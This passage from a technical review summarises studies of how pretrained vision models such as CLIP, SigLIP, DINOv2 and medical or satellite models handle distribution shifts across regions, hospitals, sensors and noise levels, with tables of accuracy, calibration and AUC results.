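| Model | Accuracy in new settings (%) | Errors driven by the background (%) | Accuracy with the object's size also changed (%) | Errors driven by the background (%) |
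|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 17.1 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512-pixel images | 64.9 | 20.3 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, 378-pixel images | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

The newer models were more accurate, but the background caused a similar or larger share of their errors. Because they made fewer errors, the share of all images they mislabelled because of a new setting still fell, from 7.5% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to 5.5% for the DFN-5B model. Small objects remained a serious problem for every model.

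For nearly all the models, the most common error in new settings was again confusing similar classes. COVAR counts mistaking a chimpanzee for a siamang, a kind of gibbon, as an error, so we can learn little from these scores about how often SigLIP 2 or the DFN-5B model would give a gibbon the broad label "monkey".

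## Gaps that remain across regions, hospitals and sensors

Most of the tests described so far use web photographs, as CLIP's pretraining did. Pictures of kitchens in poor households, satellite images, X-rays and microscope slides are probably much rarer in CLIP's data, so tests on them suggest how much pretraining helps when its data covers the target poorly. Some of these tests involve new subclasses, while others show familiar things under new imaging conditions.

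| Setting | What changes between source and target | New subclasses? |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects | Country and income of the household | Often, because one label covers quite different objects |
| Satellite images of new places | Region | Possibly, such as unfamiliar crops or buildings |
| Satellite images with new sensors, cloud or noise | Imaging conditions | No |
| Chest X-rays | Adults to children, and one dataset to another | Perhaps partly, because the children's pneumonia label merges three diagnoses |
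| Camera traps | New cameras, with the same list of species | No |
| Tissue slides | New hospitals | No |
| Digits and birds | Noise, rotation or lower resolution | No |

### Household objects

A stove may be an electric hob in one home and a clay hearth or three stones around a wood fire in another. Soap may be liquid in a pump bottle or a plain bar. If the training photographs show only hobs and pump bottles, the other kinds are unseen subclasses of "stove" and "soap". The rooms differ too, so a model that relies on fitted kitchens and tiled bathrooms also loses those cues.

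Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models, from older ImageNet networks to CLIP and DINOv2, on two sets of photographs. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures of household items from more than 50 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object from six regions. The researchers measured each model's regional gap, the largest difference in its accuracy between any two regions. Accuracy was highest in Europe and lowest in Africa.

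| Model | Gap on DollarStreet (points) | Gap on GeoDE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, average | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Best CLIP model | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-pretrained ViT | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| The same ViT, last layer retrained on DollarStreet | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Progress on ImageNet did not narrow these gaps. On DollarStreet, the gap more than tripled from the weakest model to the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in both regions, and a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its gap. Larger models and datasets did not narrow the gap either, though the results varied too much to establish a trend.

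Average accuracy on DollarStreet also improved slowly, by 0.53 points for each additional point on ImageNet, compared with an average of 1.44 points on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on DollarStreet closely (R² = 0.93), but less closely on sketches (0.75) and renditions (0.74). This is likely because web-trained models such as CLIP score well above the fitted line on drawings but not on household objects from around the world.

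The tripling of the gap may partly reflect the accuracy scale. A weak model recognises few of the objects in any region, so its gap can't be large. Suppose the probit of accuracy is always 0.5 higher for Europe than for Africa. A model with 5% accuracy in Africa would then have 12.6% in Europe, and one with 20% would have 36.6%. The gap grows from 7.6 points to 16.6, although the difference in probits hasn't changed. African households' relative disadvantage may therefore not have tripled, but these results give no evidence that it shrank.

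More representative labelled data did narrow the gap. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ViT on DollarStreet's training photographs, which raised average accuracy on DollarStreet from 23.5% to 76.8%. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how DollarStreet uses its labels. But the regional gap also fell by two-thirds on GeoDE, which wasn't used in the retraining. As with the Living-17 probes, the frozen features already held much of the necessary information. Retraining works by turning unseen subclasses, such as the hearth, into seen ones, so it doesn't help with objects that nobody has labelled yet.

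DINOv2 had the smallest gap of all the models on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, despite its moderate size of 86 million parameters. Richards and colleagues credit its carefully selected pretraining data, though they did not test this explanation. DINOv2's gap on DollarStreet was still large.

### English-only captions and quality filters

Developers often keep only image-text pairs with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of this choice on SigLIP models. They trained three models only on pairs with English captions and three on pairs from all over the world, with non-English captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs.

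| Zero-shot test | English captions only (%) | Global data, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street household items | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE objects | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 |

The average gain on Dollar Street was small, but the gain for poorer households was larger. With English-only data, accuracy was 29.9% for households with monthly incomes of up to $200 and 62.4% for those with $1,998 or more, a gap of 32.5 points. Global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. It also lowered accuracy on photographs from Europe and North America, which accounts for part of the narrowing between regions.

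ImageNet's photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, and a developer who chose between these models by ImageNet accuracy would pick the English-only one. When Pouget and colleagues mixed global and English-only data equally from the start, the model scored 48.3% on landmarks and 69.7% on ImageNet. It kept most of the gain on landmarks and lost less than one point on ImageNet. Starting with global data and switching to English-only data halfway gave 45.3% on landmarks and 70.7% on ImageNet.

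Linear probes trained to name the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken, using 25 labelled photographs per country, reached 23.2% accuracy on the English-only model's features and 36.5% on the global model's. The global features therefore contain more information about place. But naming a country is a different task from recognising a stove, and a classifier could use information about place as a spurious cue.

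A test set with images from many countries may not reveal accuracy gaps between regions. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 images for each of 36 languages, yet the models did not differ significantly when matching those images to English captions. Pouget and colleagues think tourists took most of the pictures from non-Western countries. Of the 100 images from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

In their study of up to 100 billion image-text pairs, Wang and colleagues observed that filtering for quality with a model such as CLIP may reduce the cultural diversity of the data, even though it usually improves standard benchmark scores. A plausible reason is that such a filter keeps pairs whose image and text CLIP already matches, and these are less likely to show objects that were rare in CLIP's own training data.

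Pouget and colleagues trained a filter on global data and used it to remove about 60% of the pairs. The filtered global data still gave better results than the filtered English data on Dollar Street, GeoDE and landmarks, but this doesn't show that filtering is harmless. Filtered collections did better than unfiltered ones in the earlier tests with misleading backgrounds, so the same filter might improve accuracy on those tests and lower accuracy on unfamiliar household objects.

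### Satellite images

Many satellite images include infrared or radar measurements that ordinary cameras don't record, so several groups have pretrained specialised models on satellite images. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight of these models on 11 tasks with five types of shift, including new places, dates and sensors. It paired a familiar dataset with a shifted one for each task, and compared the specialised models with general-purpose vision models and with networks trained only on the task's labels.

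*EarthShift* reports in its abstract that the specialised models did 15% to 20% worse on average on the shifted data, regardless of their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. The general-purpose models and the label-only networks were about as robust as the specialised ones. This result measures only the drop in performance, so a specialised model may still be the most accurate. The average also combines new places with new sensors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new subclasses.

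Transfer between sensors is difficult even for models designed for it. *GeoCrossBench* tests whether a model can handle a satellite that records different spectral bands from those in its training data. The best existing satellite models did not outperform DINOv3, a general-purpose model, although a new model developed alongside the benchmark did. Every model's performance fell by 5% to 25% when the test images included additional bands. This drop suggests that the models had adapted narrowly to their inputs, since a model could be expected to ignore information it doesn't need.

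A more controlled experiment changed only the imaging conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to 16 frozen networks on four satellite and aerial datasets, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

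| Pretraining | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Calibration error, clean (points) | Moderate cloud (points) | Heaviest cloud (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 84.7 | 3.4 | 40 | 56 |
| General photographs | 83.9 | 3.8 | 24 | 39 |

Averaged over the altered images, the satellite-pretrained networks were slightly less accurate than the general ones, so their specialised pretraining again brought no extra robustness. They were also more overconfident. Their features changed less when cloud or noise obscured the image, but lost about as much useful information as those of the general networks. This could explain the overconfidence, since a probe given nearly the same features will report nearly the same confidence. However, the evidence for this explanation is correlational, and one satellite model, Panopticon, had stable features without being especially overconfident.

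The two groups also differ in architecture and training. General-purpose pretraining often uses images that have been deliberately blurred or recoloured, which might prepare a network for these particular tests. Developers can't rely on a network's confidence to catch the errors. Under severe shifts, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence barely raised accuracy on the rest.

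### Chest X-rays from adults to children

Children's chests differ from adults' in anatomy, in which diseases are common, and in how some of those diseases look on an X-ray. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted six large pretrained models and two smaller ImageNet-pretrained networks using about 12,000 adult X-rays and no children's X-rays, then tested them on both groups. The five labels were pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding.

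The table gives the AUC for children, averaged over the five labels, and the gap between adults and children. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Pretraining data | Linear probe: children (%) | Linear probe: gap (points) | Full fine-tuning: children (%) | Full fine-tuning: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 79.2 | 13.1 | 78.8 | 14.4 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 79.3 | 12.7 | 76.5 | 15.9 |
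| BiomedCLIP | Images and text from scientific papers | 75.0 | 10.5 | 71.8 | 14.3 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 57.2 | 26.2 | 71.1 | 13.6 |
| CLIP | Web images and captions | 53.0 | 20.3 | 68.5 | 13.2 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 39.2 | 41.4 | 68.2 | 19.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet with labels | 56.1 | 21.5 | 66.4 | 22.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet with labels | 46.8 | 27.6 | 50.8 | 24.6 |

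With linear probes, the three strongest models on children's X-rays all had medical pretraining, and their gaps of 10 to 13 points were roughly half those of the ImageNet networks. But medical pretraining alone was not enough. BioViL-T also had it, and its gap was the largest of all. Its AUC fell from 80.7% on adults to 39.2% on children, so it tended to score children with a condition lower than children without it.

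RAD-DINO and DINOv2 are the closest to a matched pair, since they have the same architecture and size. With linear probes, RAD-DINO's gap was half as large as DINOv2's. After full fine-tuning, the gaps were similar, though RAD-DINO was still almost 8 points better on children. Pretraining on X-rays probably explains much of RAD-DINO's advantage, but the models also had different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Specialised pretraining seems to have helped more with X-rays than with satellite images.

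Full fine-tuning did better on average than linear probing, but the results for individual models fit the earlier findings on feature distortion better than the average does. MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, whose features already suited X-rays, did best on children when the researchers froze those features. CLIP's features suited X-rays poorly, and full fine-tuning raised its AUC on children by more than 15 points.

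The adult and child datasets differ in labelling as well as age. Three radiologists labelled each adult training image, and the researchers counted a disease as present if any of them reported it, while only one radiologist labelled each child's image. The children's pneumonia label also combines pneumonia, bronchopneumonia and pleuropneumonia, so it may include types that were rare in the adult data. The study doesn't report separate results for these types, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from new subclasses. Some diseases also had very few cases among the children, which makes the averages less reliable.

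In an earlier experiment that Inácio and colleagues cite, Tang and colleagues raised a network's AUC on children from 0.893 to 0.963 by adapting it with unlabelled X-rays of children. This suggests a practical remedy, since a hospital may have many such images even if no radiologist has time to label them.

### Camera traps and tissue slides with few labels

Pretraining should be most valuable when labelled data is scarce. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models on five environmental tasks with data from around the world, and found that pretraining tends to improve robustness when labelled data is limited. It is less clear that a developer with few labels should choose the model with the largest pretraining dataset.

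Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared CLIP with models pretrained only on ImageNet. They froze each network and trained a classifier on its features, using 1,370 to 25,931 labelled camera-trap photographs or 3,000 to 30,000 labelled tissue patches. They then tested the classifier on images from new cameras or a new hospital. The table gives accuracy averaged over three amounts of training data. Every network is a ViT-B/16, and DINO learned from ImageNet photographs without their labels.

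| Pretraining | Familiar cameras (%) | New cameras (%) | Familiar hospitals (%) | New hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet with labels | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Larger ImageNet collection with labels | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| DINO | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

DINO beat CLIP on both tasks, although CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images. The difference was 7 points for the new hospital but less than one point for the new cameras. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection also gave worse results than standard ImageNet on both target sets, so more pretraining data did not reliably help.

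The raw gap is again misleading on the camera traps, where DINO lost more accuracy than CLIP but was more accurate on both sets. Zero-shot CLIP, which had no training on either set, was more accurate on the new cameras than on the familiar ones. The two sets therefore probably differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of an unfamiliar camera.

CLIP kept its advantage on ImageNet, where it averaged 57.4% zero-shot on five shifted versions of the dataset. Fitting a new classifier to its features with 1 to 13 labelled images per class lowered this to 27.5%, still above DINO's 22.0%. With so few labels, a developer would do better to keep CLIP's text-based classifier on ImageNet, but on tissue slides that classifier would be no better than guessing.

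Singh and colleagues also tried several methods for making fine-tuned models more robust. On camera traps, averaging CLIP's zero-shot and fine-tuned weights was the only method that improved robustness with every amount of labelled data. With the full training set, averaging raised accuracy on new cameras by 4.8 points over an ImageNet-pretrained reference model, while the two-step method with CLIP lowered it by 6.1 points.

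The same averaging method was the only one that consistently helped on tissue slides, but there the researchers set α to 1. In the formula given earlier, α = 1 uses the fine-tuned weights alone, so the improvement can't have come from averaging. Effective robustness is a poor guide on tissue slides because accuracy on familiar hospitals only weakly predicts accuracy on new ones.

### Increasing degrees of shift

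Most benchmarks test a shift at only one strength, but Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) increased it in small steps in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. In one experiment, they trained small networks from scratch on clean and very slightly noisy handwritten digits, then tested them at ten levels of noise. A good score at one level was a poor guide to the score at the next. With ordinary training, the networks that did best at level 4 averaged 77.8% there, but only 47.7% at level 5 and 26.5% at level 6. A larger ResNet-50 dropped less at first, from 97.4% to 84.0%, but then fell to 54.8%.

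Pretraining made some of these failures worse. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to CLIP and ImageNet-pretrained networks and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same clean digits. All were about equally accurate on clean digits, but at the first level of noise the CLIP ResNet-50 lost over 40 points more accuracy than the network trained from scratch. They suggest that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. Their results with rotated digits are consistent with this. Rotation is more common in photographs, and the pretrained models were slightly worse under mild and moderate rotation but much better under strong rotation.

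They also compared ImageNet-pretrained networks with CLIP on 15 of ImageNet's bird classes, using images with added noise or reduced resolution. The ImageNet-pretrained networks were generally more robust, and their lead grew as the images got worse. But they had already trained on the same 15 classes with labels, an advantage that has little to do with noise. The test is therefore weak evidence that ImageNet pretraining is more robust in general.

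Even a little exposure to the shift could help considerably. When Li and colleagues fitted the probes to slightly noisy digits as well as clean ones, the ImageNet-pretrained networks became much more robust to stronger noise.
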